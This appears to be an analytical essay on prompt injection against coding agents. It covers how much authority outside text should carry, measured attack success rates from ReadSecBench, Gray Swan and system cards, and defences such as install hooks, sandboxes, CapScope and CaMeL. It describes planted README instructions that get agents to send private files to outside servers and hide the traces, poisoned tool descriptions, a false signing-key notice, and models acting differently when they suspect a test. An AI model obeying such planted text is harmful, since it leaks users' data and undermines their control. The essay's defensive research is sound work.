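Verified provenance, meaning evidence of who wrote a text and whether anyone has changed it since, could close that gap. If authority depended on provenance, NVIDIA's planted file would have had none, because no maintainer had reviewed it. A changed tool description would lose its authority until the user approved it again. An ordinary program can make these checks without understanding the text. A text's own claims about who wrote it are a poor substitute, and Anthropic wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

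But a known author can still be wrong or dishonest. Clerk's page came from Clerk, yet its command could still fetch a stranger's package. The publisher of postmark-mcp released working versions before adding the line that copied users' emails, so a signature on every version would have been valid. A strict provenance rule would also exclude most of the documentation agents need today. None of the hosting companies that webhosting.today checked had signed its llms.txt, for example.

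The remaining rule is to base the check on how much damage the action could do, regardless of who wrote the text. This works for honest mistakes as well as attacks. It also doesn't require the agent to recognise a deception, which is useful because OpenAI finds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through believable stories. The same command can deserve different treatment depending on where it runs. OpenAI wants its models to behave differently in a terminal on the user's own computer than in a disposable sandbox.

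alokrm (2026), in *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions*, describes how to apply this idea to an assistant that summarises support tickets. Before the model reads the ticket, the application records who the user is, which ticket they selected and where the summary may appear. If the ticket contains a request to send an email, the model might fall for it and ask for the email tool. The application refuses because email is not part of the task. The ticket supplies the text for the summary, but it cannot supply permission for anything else.

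A record of permitted actions works well for a narrow task, but for a broad one like "Add payments to this app", the agent may need to install packages, use the network and edit files throughout the project. The record would then have to include much of what an attacker needs. Some harmful actions also look harmless. If a page wrongly gives amounts in dollars for a service that expects cents, the agent could add one ordinary line of code that undercharges every customer by a factor of 100. Asking the user to check everything doesn't solve this either, because OpenAI warns that confirming trivial actions can train users to approve every request automatically.

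### One command in five places

Suppose a user asks an agent to add payments with library X, and the agent finds the command `pip install library-x`, which downloads the package from PyPI. The table shows how each rule would treat the command depending on which of five places it was found in. In the last column, installing a package counts as high-risk because it runs someone else's code.

| Where the command appears | Information only | Delegation | Provenance | Possible damage |
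|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Run it, because a principal asked | Run it | Run it if the user wrote it and did not paste it | Check the package first |
| The project's AGENTS.md | Evidence of how the project installs the library | Run it, because the project decides its own setup | Run it if the file matches a reviewed version | Check the package first |
| The vendor's llms.txt | Evidence of the package's name | Run it, because the user chose library X | Run it if the vendor controls both the site and the package | Check the package first |
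| A tool description | Evidence, if the tool needs the library | Not enough, because the operator's authority covers only its own tools | Run it if the operator is known and the text has not changed since approval | Check the package first |
| A stranger's comment | A lead to check | No authority | No authority | Check the package first |

Text in a user's message may not carry the user's authority, because people paste text they haven't read. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for sensitive data and forward it. The assistant should write the summary and ask the user about that request.

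If `library-x` is the right package, an agent following any of the four rules can end up installing it. The user wants the library, and even an agent that gives a stranger's comment no authority can confirm the name with the vendor.

The rules differ more if the name is wrong. Suppose the vendor's real package has a slightly different name, someone else has registered `library-x`, and the mistake has spread to all five places. An agent that treats the vendor's page as reliable information installs the wrong package. Under delegation, an agent also installs it if the command is in the user's message, AGENTS.md or llms.txt. Provenance helps only if the agent or harness checks who owns the package as well as who wrote the page. A check based on possible damage would apply however trustworthy the source of the command seems, even if it is the user's own message, but it might still miss a well-disguised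 package.

For an install command, then, the state of the package matters more than where the agent found its name. The source matters more for the rule about Japanese comments, which does no damage wherever it appears. The agent should still follow that rule in the project's AGENTS.md and ignore it in a stranger's comment, a difference that only delegation explains.

These rules can work together. Outside text starts with no practical authority. The user can delegate some to the text's author on chosen subjects, and provenance can show that the text comes from that author. Dangerous actions should be checked even when both delegation and provenance are established. OpenAI's Spec already combines delegation with a concern for possible damage, but it leaves the model to judge both. It does little to establish provenance, which a model can't verify from the text alone.

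### Site rules, advertising and strangers' advice

Some site owners and maintainers write to visiting agents to tell them what not to do. The 345 defensive texts in the GitHub census include requests to leave part of a form for a person to fill in. These owners and maintainers have authority over their sites and projects, even though the user has not delegated anything to them and complying may make the agent less useful. If a project doesn't accept pull requests written by AI, a user doesn't gain the right to submit one by sending an agent. Respecting such limits is consistent with Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should consider the interests of people who are not its principals.

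The owner's authority does not extend to the user's affairs. An instruction to hide a step from the user, or to skip a security check on a package, is also a request not to do something, but it works against the person the agent serves. Nakibly and Babo, who define an attack by its victim, make a similar distinction between a project that configures its own triage agent by telling it to skip an issue and an outsider who attacks that agent by telling it to skip a security check.

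Obeying a mistaken prohibition usually does little harm if the agent tells the user why it stopped. The agent should also check the rule where it can, because a site's files can disagree. Proform.com's llms.txt, for example, listed Common Crawl's crawler as blocked, while the site's robots.txt allowed it.

It is less clear what an agent should do if an owner prohibits something the user could freely do by hand, such as comparing a shop's prices with a competitor's. If agents always complied, any shop could opt out of comparison, but if they never did, owners could keep agents off their sites only by blocking them. The two companies' rules for outside text do not settle this. An agent could reasonably tell the user about the notice and let them decide, at least where only the shop's preference is at stake.

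A vendor that asks agents to favour its product is an authority on what the product does, but not on whether it is the best choice for a particular user. An agent can believe the vendor's claim that library X supports refunds and still disregard the instruction to always recommend the library. If the user has already chosen library X, a note recommending the vendor's new plugin over the old one is useful documentation. But if the user has asked which payment library to choose, the vendor's recommendation of its own product is advertising.

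The Model Spec applies a similar standard to OpenAI itself. Its models may not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal, and should avoid steering users towards paid plans unless this clearly fits the users' own goals. It would be odd if another company could get models to steer users towards its paid plans by adding a sentence to its llms.txt. In one of OpenAI's examples, a comment promoting a cryptocurrency includes a note to language models that it is definitely not spam. A model working as a spam filter should still mark it as spam.

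A check based on how much damage an action could do would miss most promotion, because recommending a product is not dangerous. The harm comes from many slightly worse choices, and the user may never learn that a vendor's text influenced those choices. An agent can reduce this risk by comparing independent sources and telling the user when a recommendation comes from the vendor.

Good advice can also come from someone the agent has no reason to trust. Suppose a stranger comments on GitHub that version 3.1 of library X writes card numbers to a log file. If this is true, ignoring it could harm the shop's customers. The comment has no practical authority and little epistemic authority, but the agent can check the claim without trusting the stranger. It can make a test payment and read the log, or look for the problem in the vendor's release notes.

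The assistant should also consider what the comment recommends. Pausing the installation and telling the user takes little effort and is easy to undo, so a plausible warning is reason enough. Installing a "fixed" copy from the commenter's own account would need much stronger evidence, since a false security warning is a good way to get someone to install malware. In another of OpenAI's examples, a web page offers to check whether a user qualifies for a tax credit if the assistant puts their social security number and income in a web address. The assistant should send the page nothing, keep looking, and answer from official sources.

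A stranger's comment can sometimes correct an error in a vendor's documentation. Before Clerk corrected its documentation, a commenter could have pointed out that the official command might fetch a package Clerk did not own. An agent that simply ranked its sources would have believed Clerk over the commenter.

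## How often models follow instructions they should not

To test whether models apply rules about authority, researchers give a model an ordinary task and plant an instruction in something it will read. For example, they might ask a coding agent to install a project whose README contains a request to send a private file to an outside server. They run many such trials and report the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent follows the planted instruction.

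How often attacks succeed depends on what counts as success. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of tool servers, the rate was 22.9% if you count every trial in which the model requested the harmful action, but 2.8% if you count only those in which the data was delivered. In a public competition, the security company Gray Swan counted an attempt as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Over three weeks, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded.

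Tests also differ in whether the attacker can adapt. In a fixed test such as MCPTox, every model faces the same attacks. This makes models easy to compare, but a developer may have trained its newest model on similar attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how a model or its defences respond and rewrites the attack. The attacker can be a person, as in Gray Swan's competition, or another model.

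### How a small rate grows

Suppose a planted instruction works 1% of the time. If every attempt has the same chance and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63.4% after 100 and 86.6% after 200.

Real attempts are not independent in this way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. The formula would predict 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy ones and keep failing in the hard ones, so the formula overestimates the success rate over a long series.

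An attacker who plants instructions on a web page can reach many agents without targeting the same person twice. If 1,000 agents read the page and each has a 1% chance of obeying, 10 will obey on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

### ReadSecBench

*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow instructions planted in README files, which they often read when they install a project. Its benchmark, ReadSecBench, contains 500 real README files from GitHub, 100 each from projects in Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. One person added an instruction to the setup or requirements section of each file, and two others checked that it looked plausible there. The instructions asked the agent to send a private file to someone else, and some also asked it to remove the traces.

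The main experiments used Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had access to a terminal, files and the network. An attack counted as successful only if the private data reached an outside server, so it failed if the agent sent a placeholder or the wrong file. For the main comparisons, the researchers drew 200 of the files at random, repeated this three times and averaged the results.

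The attacks succeeded in up to 85% of trials. The success rate was similar across programming languages and stayed high regardless of where the instruction appeared in the file or how little of the file it took up.

Kao and colleagues compared four wordings: a plain command, a suggestion, a request on behalf of the team and a reference to company policy. The agent leaked the file most often when given a plain command. It refused suggestions more often, and its logs show that it tended to skip steps that looked optional. The other two wordings fell in between.

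They also moved the instruction from the README to a linked document, up to five links away. The table shows how many of seven trials succeeded for three of the actions they tested.

| Planted action | In the README | 1 link away | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the file through an application | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy the file with a system command | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
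| Email the file | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With seven trials per cell, a difference of one or two trials means little, but the gap between email and the other actions is too large to be chance. Kao and colleagues suggest that agents should follow no more than one level of links. That limit would do little to stop a deliberate attacker, because the attack worked about as well when it was in the README itself.

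To compare models, they built a simpler agent with simulated tools, some of which would have leaked data if real. They ran it on 150 of the files with each of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models called a leaking tool in 46% to 79% of runs. These rates can't be compared with the 85%, because here an attack counted as successful as soon as the model called the tool.

Another agent, OpenDevin, found the right file and wrote a correct command to send it, but its sandbox blocked the connection. Kao and colleagues describe this as a gap in capability, not security. But the block worked as a security measure for the user, because the file never left the machine.

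### Whether reviewers noticed

Fifteen people at a European university each reviewed three README files, and none identified the planted instructions. In 24 of the 45 reviews, the reviewer reported nothing abnormal. In 18, the reviewer mentioned only grammar or awkward phrasing, and in the other three, the reviewer had a vague sense that something was inappropriate.

The reviewers were mostly graduate students with technical backgrounds. Their task was to suggest changes that would make the files clearer, and nobody told them to look for attacks. The result shows that a planted instruction can get past ordinary proofreading, which is often the only review a documentation change gets, but not that a security reviewer would miss it.

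Kao and colleagues tested several models as reviewers by asking them whether each README was safe. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 each flagged 90% of the poisoned files and none of the clean ones. When the instruction was behind a link, GPT-4o caught only 30% and o3 only 10%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the agent in the main experiments, flagged 30% of the poisoned files and none of those with a poisoned link. All the rates are multiples of 10%, so each was probably measured on only a few files.

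Rule-based scanners did worse. Three flagged 70% to 90% of the clean files because commands and web addresses are normal in a setup guide. A scanner built for prompt injection flagged 30% of both the clean and the poisoned files, so a flag did not indicate whether a file was poisoned. Kao and colleagues conclude that no existing detector is reliable. The results support this for linked documents, but the conclusion understates how well GPT-4o and o3 did on text in the README itself, at least on this small sample.

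### Why a setup step is harder to refuse

The phrase "ignore previous instructions" openly conflicts with the user's request. A model trained to rank its sources has learned to handle such conflicts, and that phrase probably appears in many of its training examples. But a step to back up the project's settings before installing does not conflict with anything. The user asked for an installation, and real README files contain similar steps.

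An agent can recognize such a step by its effect. A backup to a server that the project has no reason to use is suspicious, but to notice this the agent has to work out where the file would go and know what the project needs. The email results suggest that the agent in ReadSecBench often judged requests by how they looked instead. It was far more willing to copy a private file to a stranger's server than to email the same file to a stranger, although the harm is the same. Kao and colleagues found that it refused email requests much more often, so the extra steps that email takes don't fully explain the difference.

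Newer agents have the same weakness in some settings. The AI Now Institute's 2026 attack on agents reviewing a third-party library worked on agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

None of these tests covers honest mistakes, such as an outdated package name in a setup guide.

### Results for current models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date. For newer models, the most detailed figures come from system cards, in which developers publish a model's safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a fixed and an adaptive test of coding agents, both using attacks from Gray Swan.

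The fixed test has 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions, spread over 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen. Single attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time across all scenarios and 0.3% in the coding scenarios alone. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate across all scenarios after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

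Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special defences against prompt injection. As Anthropic understands it, the other companies' models ran through their public services, which may include such defences. On the other hand, Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitors had not attacked, because attacks tend to work better on the model they were written for. The test therefore measures how well a model resists attacks designed for other models.

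The adaptive test uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios. Shade makes 200 attempts in each scenario. Gray Swan has also built a stronger version that trained for longer and uses more varied attacks. The table gives the share of successful attempts against models that could write out their reasoning first. "Probes" are separate safeguards that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

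| Model | First attacker | First attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Probes helped every model, but when the stronger attacker had 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 with probes on, it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

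The Fable 5.1 figures mostly describe the older Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic runs a classifier that sends requests resembling hacking to that model. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was on one of those requests. Nearly nine in ten of the attacks it received must have worked. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests and followed none of the attacks.

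This is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have included the most dangerous attacks, so the remaining 2,826 were not a random sample. Since users get the same fallback, 56.87% is a fair result for the product without probes, but it gives little indication of how well Fable 5.1 would do alone.

Attacks succeeded much less often in Anthropic's other tests, which cover agents that use a screen or a browser. In the screen tests, Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1. In the browser tests, attacks developed against an older Claude model worked 2.64% of the time without safeguards and never worked with both the probes and auto mode's classifier switched on. These results don't apply to a coding agent with a shell.

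OpenAI's published scores are less detailed. On 7 October, the company reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If attempts are independent, the 2.87% failure rate for indirect injections would give an attacker a 25% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. This rate is not comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies used different tests.

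The Shade results are for the previous generation of models, because both companies have since released newer ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November.

Independent researchers have mostly used fixed attacks and found low success rates against recent models. In Nakibly and Babo's trials, four of five models followed none of the 43 hidden attacks from GitHub. Shaikh and Montaruli's poisoned tool descriptions succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 0.4% of trials, compared with 86.87% for the stronger Shade attacker. These tests covered different tasks and defined success differently, and the fallback to Opus 4.8 also affects the Shade figure. Still, the gap is so wide that the difference between fixed attacks and a trained attacker probably accounts for some of it.

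### Is training closing the gap?

These results may mean that developers are gradually training the problem away, and the screen tests are the best evidence for this. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, in such a test without safeguards, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. The second figure equals 11 out of 14, and the later test of Fable 5.1 had 14 scenarios, of which Shade succeeded in two. If the scenarios were the same, the drop from 11 to two is a large improvement within a year, though Gray Swan may have changed the attacker in between.

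The other reading is that models resist known attacks well but remain weak against new ones, and the evidence for this is strong in coding. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in the February test. Against Opus 5, a later model, one Shade attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%, in the same 40 scenarios. Both runs used the same model, so the whole increase came from the attacker. Changes in the published coding results over 2026 mainly reflect improvements in Gray Swan's attacks.

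Shade may also exaggerate the danger. It trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker rarely knows the victim's exact setup and risks detection with every failure. Anthropic describes this as a highly permissive threat model. But a real attacker who could practise on the current model might do better than the first version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models and then ran unchanged on the new ones.

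Gray Swan found that some runs labelled "without thinking" had in fact allowed the model to reason first, which further complicates comparisons with earlier system cards. The stronger attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5 when the model could reason and 40.30% when it could not.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes behaviour. The audit did not measure prompt injection, but a model that suspects a test could be more careful with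 a planted instruction than it would be in real use.

Recent Claude models resist most published attacks, so an attacker who copies an old attack will usually fail. One attacker succeeded in nine out of ten attempts against Opus 5 but only about one in five against Sonnet 5, which shows that training or design also makes a real difference. Yet that attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of Sonnet 5's 40 scenarios, so no model in the test could safely read hostile text repeatedly with access to a shell.

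To find out whether models are becoming harder to attack, testers would have to train a new attacker against each model with the same budget, try it on scenarios it had not seen, and report how many attempts it needed to succeed. If that number rose steadily from one model to the next, it would mean that training was making models more resistant. The published results can't show this, because the attackers and the models both changed over the same period.

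## Checks that do not rely on the model's judgement

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow planted instructions, and resistance doesn't help when a page written in good faith contains a bad command. Other checks don't rely on a model to judge whether a text is trustworthy. Some run before an agent reads the page, and others run when the agent tries to act on what it has read.

### What publishers can do

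A publisher can run every install command in its documentation on a clean machine. The machine has to be clean because a faulty command may still work where the plugin is already installed, as Clerk's did. If a package name is unregistered, the command fails, and the publisher can correct the page before anyone claims the name. Once a stranger has registered the name, the command may run without an error, so the test should also check that the package belongs to the expected owner. Any domain that a command downloads a script from needs the same checks.

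Automated scores for agent-facing documentation can miss this problem. Fern's *Clerk — Agent Score* (2026) gave Clerk's documentation 74 points out of 100 in April, more than three months before OSV listed the stranger's package. It confirmed that ten sampled links worked and marked the llms.txt file down for being 297,392 characters long. Neither check would reveal an install command that names an unregistered package.

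Publishers can also register the package names themselves. An empty package makes the command useless but harmless. The publisher has to register each name before anyone else does, and then protect the account that owns the package for as long as old copies of the page circulate.

*The file nobody watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) advises companies to catch tampering by sending the security team an alert whenever llms.txt changes. This takes little effort for a short file that rarely changes. If a plugin regenerates the file, most alerts will be routine, and the team could overlook one caused by a planted sentence. An alert also misses a command that becomes dangerous without a change to the text, such as one that points to a domain that has since lapsed. The article suggests checking links every quarter, but a lapsed domain could then go unnoticed for three months.

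A signature would let an agent confirm who published a file and that nobody had changed it since. llms.txt has no signing standard, but some designs for other agent files require signatures. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), for example, describes a system that won't install unsigned extensions. A signature doesn't show that a file's content is correct, though, and Clerk could have signed its page with the faulty command on it.

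### What registries do

Neither npm nor PyPI reviews a new package before release, and anyone with an email address can publish one, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). Both registries do help protect existing packages from hijacking. With trusted publishing, a maintainer links a package to an automated build system, which can then release versions without a long-lived password that an attacker could steal. PyPI added this feature in 2023 and npm in July 2025, according to a blog post by Robert. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes an added review step, in which a maintainer must approve the version uploaded by the build system before it is released. Because the reviewer is the package's own maintainer, a stranger who has claimed a stale name can approve a malicious version.

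Package managers, the programs that download and install packages, have also become stricter. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) reports that npm 12, released on 8 July 2026, no longer runs install scripts by default, so users must approve any package that needs one to finish installing. By default, it also no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories or other web addresses (The Hacker News, 2026). Malicious code outside the install script can still run later, when a program imports the package or npx runs its command.

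Another defence is to wait before installing a new release. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package, were downloaded more than 119,000 times in 2026 in the less than three hours before the registry removed them. A one-day wait would have avoided them. By default, pnpm 11, an alternative to npm, does not install versions less than 24 hours old. npm has had a similar option since February 2026, but Robert notes that it is off by default. Waiting can also delay urgent security fixes by a day.

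Skills have fewer protections than software in older registries. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that skill authors publish their work without lock files (records of the exact versions to install) or the automated tests and updates that help keep vulnerable versions out of those registries.

### Filtering and fingerprinting text

A harness can strip hidden text before the model sees it. Removing HTML comments stopped every attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay. However, it does nothing about visible instructions, and it also removes comments that some projects use to coordinate their agents.

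A harness can also store a fingerprint, or hash, of each tool description when the user approves it. If the hash has changed by the next session, the harness can block the tool until the user approves the new description. This would catch a rug pull, but not a description that was malicious from the start or a server whose code steals data. The user would also have to review legitimate edits, and might soon approve them all without reading them.

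*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) applies hash checking to agent definitions, which are files that contain prompts. Its installer hashes the content it fetches and stops if the result doesn't match the registry's hash. Plugin4Shell worked because four agents skipped that comparison for plugins. The design also uses a key to protect its record of what it has installed, but by default any program running under the user's account can read the key and forge the record. The record is therefore better for detecting accidental changes than tampering by malware already on the machine.

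### Checking a package before it runs

To test how well agents check packages on their own, Bagmar and Saraf asked nine combinations of harness and model to set up Python projects whose documentation or code led to a bad package. The agents nearly always caught obvious misspellings, such as "tranformers" for "transformers". But most of them installed packages from untrusted registries, and every combination installed versions with known vulnerabilities in all 30 runs. The harness also affected the results. In one comparison, the same model caught an attack in 10 of 10 runs with one harness and 9 of 30 with another. None of the four harnesses checked packages automatically.

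They then wrote a hook of about 400 lines for Claude Code that runs before each `pip install` command. Among other things, it checks whether:

- the name closely resembles that of a popular package
- the package exists and how old it is
- the package comes from an untrusted source
- the version has a known vulnerability

The hook caught the attack in 10 of 11 scenarios. It missed an error message that recommended a real but unrelated package, which passed every automated test. All the models refused that package because it was not in the project's list of dependencies. The hook, in turn, blocked the vulnerable package versions, which no model had refused.

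The name and source checks wrongly flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages on PyPI. This is weak evidence about the age check, which is more likely to flag new packages that few people use yet. The hook covers only pip commands, and Bagmar and Saraf tested it on the scenarios they had built it to catch.

A registry shows which account owns a package, but to check that this is the right owner, a program also needs to know which account the vendor uses. On npm, a scope such as @clerk can identify the vendor's account. Many packages have no scope, and for those a harness would need a list of owners from the vendor.

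### How carefully people read permission prompts

A permission prompt gives a person the last chance to stop a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. In a more telling experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

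The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the study to support auto mode, whose classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected only six of the commands it allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. But the classifier is itself a model, and after improvements it still missed 7% of the attacks in tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

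Surveys give a more favourable picture, probably because people overestimate how careful they are. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

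Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

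Even a careful reader may not learn much from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show a command but not how it will affect the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

Writing rules in advance doesn't solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared user-written rules with approval of each action and with automated review in a study of 113 participants. Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked the fewest actions that went beyond the user's request. People set most rules to "ask", then approved the harmful actions when prompted.

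Prompts would probably work better if they were rarer and showed what was about to change. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users will have rejected some of those plans because of taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that people read plans.

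### Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, even if both the model and the user have approved the command. In Kao and colleagues' tests, OpenDevin's sandbox prevented a leak this way.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. If the sandbox blocks the package registry, for instance, the agent can't install a library from it until someone adds the registry to the list of permitted addresses.

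In November 2026 Willison described a sandbox outside the agent that also protects credentials. All network traffic goes through a proxy (a program that relays requests), which allows connections only to listed addresses. The proxy adds the real passwords and keys to outgoing requests, so the agent never has them. In the web shop, planted text could not get the agent to reveal the payment key, but it could still get the agent to request a refund, because the proxy would add the key to that request too.

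Data can also leave through a permitted address. If an agent is allowed to open pull requests on GitHub, it can put private text in one. A stricter list of permitted addresses prevents some of these leaks but also blocks more legitimate work.

### How CapScope limits each agent

A sandbox usually applies one set of limits to a whole task. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) proposes narrower permissions for each agent working on the task. The paper's system, CapScope, is part of the harness.

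In one example, a developer asks a coordinating agent to fix a login system's failing tests. The agent hands the work to a runner, which runs the tests, and a patcher, which edits the code. An attacker has planted a false notice in the test output that a signing key has changed, with an instruction to write a new one into a source file. With that key, the attacker could forge logins. The file is an ordinary part of the project, so a list of forbidden files wouldn't include it. A policy for the whole task can't forbid edits to source files either, because the patcher has to make them.

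CapScope handles the task as follows:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks this prediction and fixes it as the upper limit for the whole task. The limit is stored outside the agents' context, so nothing they read later can widen it.
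3. When the coordinator delegates work, it requests permissions for the new agent. CapScope grants only those that fall within the task's limit.
4. Before every tool call, the harness checks the permissions of the agent that made it and rejects the call if none applies.

Each permission has an effect type (read, write or execute) and a test φ that the call's arguments must pass. For a tool call t with arguments a, the rule is:

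allow (t, a) if the agent holds some permission (e, φ) with e = effect(t) and φ(a) = true

The patcher might have a write permission that covers only files inside src/. The runner can read the tests and run pytest, a Python testing program, but it has no write permission. If the message about the signing key leads it to try to edit the file, the harness rejects the call. CapScope also splits compound commands and checks each part, so permission to run pytest doesn't cover a second command added after it.

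Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three other arrangements. They used five small Python repairs and planted an instruction in one of five places: a README, an AGENTS.md, a skill, a code comment or test output. The instruction asked for something that could be normal maintenance but that the repair didn't need. With three trials of each combination, this came to:

4 arrangements × 5 repairs × 5 places × 3 trials = 300 runs

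| Permissions | Attack succeeded | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference because the attacks used ordinary project operations. The shared policy removed permissions the task didn't need, but still gave every agent all the permissions that any of them needed. CapScope stopped most of the remaining attacks and completed as many repairs.

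CapScope did not make the model harder to fool, as it still attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs. Three attacks succeeded, all from AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues explain that an agent can receive broader permissions than its job needs, and that planted text can influence which permissions the coordinator requests. In both cases, the action has to fall within the limit set at the start.

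On average, runs with CapScope took more than twice as long as runs with no limits. Five runs reached the 15-minute cutoff and raised the mean, while the median was 208 seconds. Much of the extra time probably came from agents that kept trying after a refusal, since they repeated the forbidden action in 27 of the 34 runs. A user watching the session could have stopped them. An overly narrow limit caused only two of the seven failed repairs. In two others, the runner worked out the correct edit but it never reached the patcher, and the last three had passing tests but ran out of time.

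The results come from one model, Qwen3.5-flash, and short repairs whose needs are fairly easy to predict. Adding a payment library would be harder, because CapScope would have to predict the install commands in its first step, without reading any documentation. CapScope also doesn't control what a permitted command does. pytest runs the project's own code, which could contain an attack, so a sandbox is still necessary.

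### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

CapScope's agents read untrusted text and then decide what to do. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates these jobs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program as its plan. A second model extracts values from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with information such as its origin, and checks a policy before every tool call.

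Suppose a user asks for an email with the total of the latest invoice. The first model plans to find the invoice, have the second model read the total, and email that total to the user. Text planted in the invoice might make the second model return a wrong total, but the text can't add a tool call or otherwise change the plan.

The labels matter because separation alone doesn't protect private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example without labels, in which planted text gets the second model to quote private notes in its answer. The plan then sends that answer as a reply. With labels, a policy can block the message based on where its contents came from.

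According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, while keeping task performance comparable. The CapScope paper notes that CaMeL's tests covered web and email agents, not coding agents.

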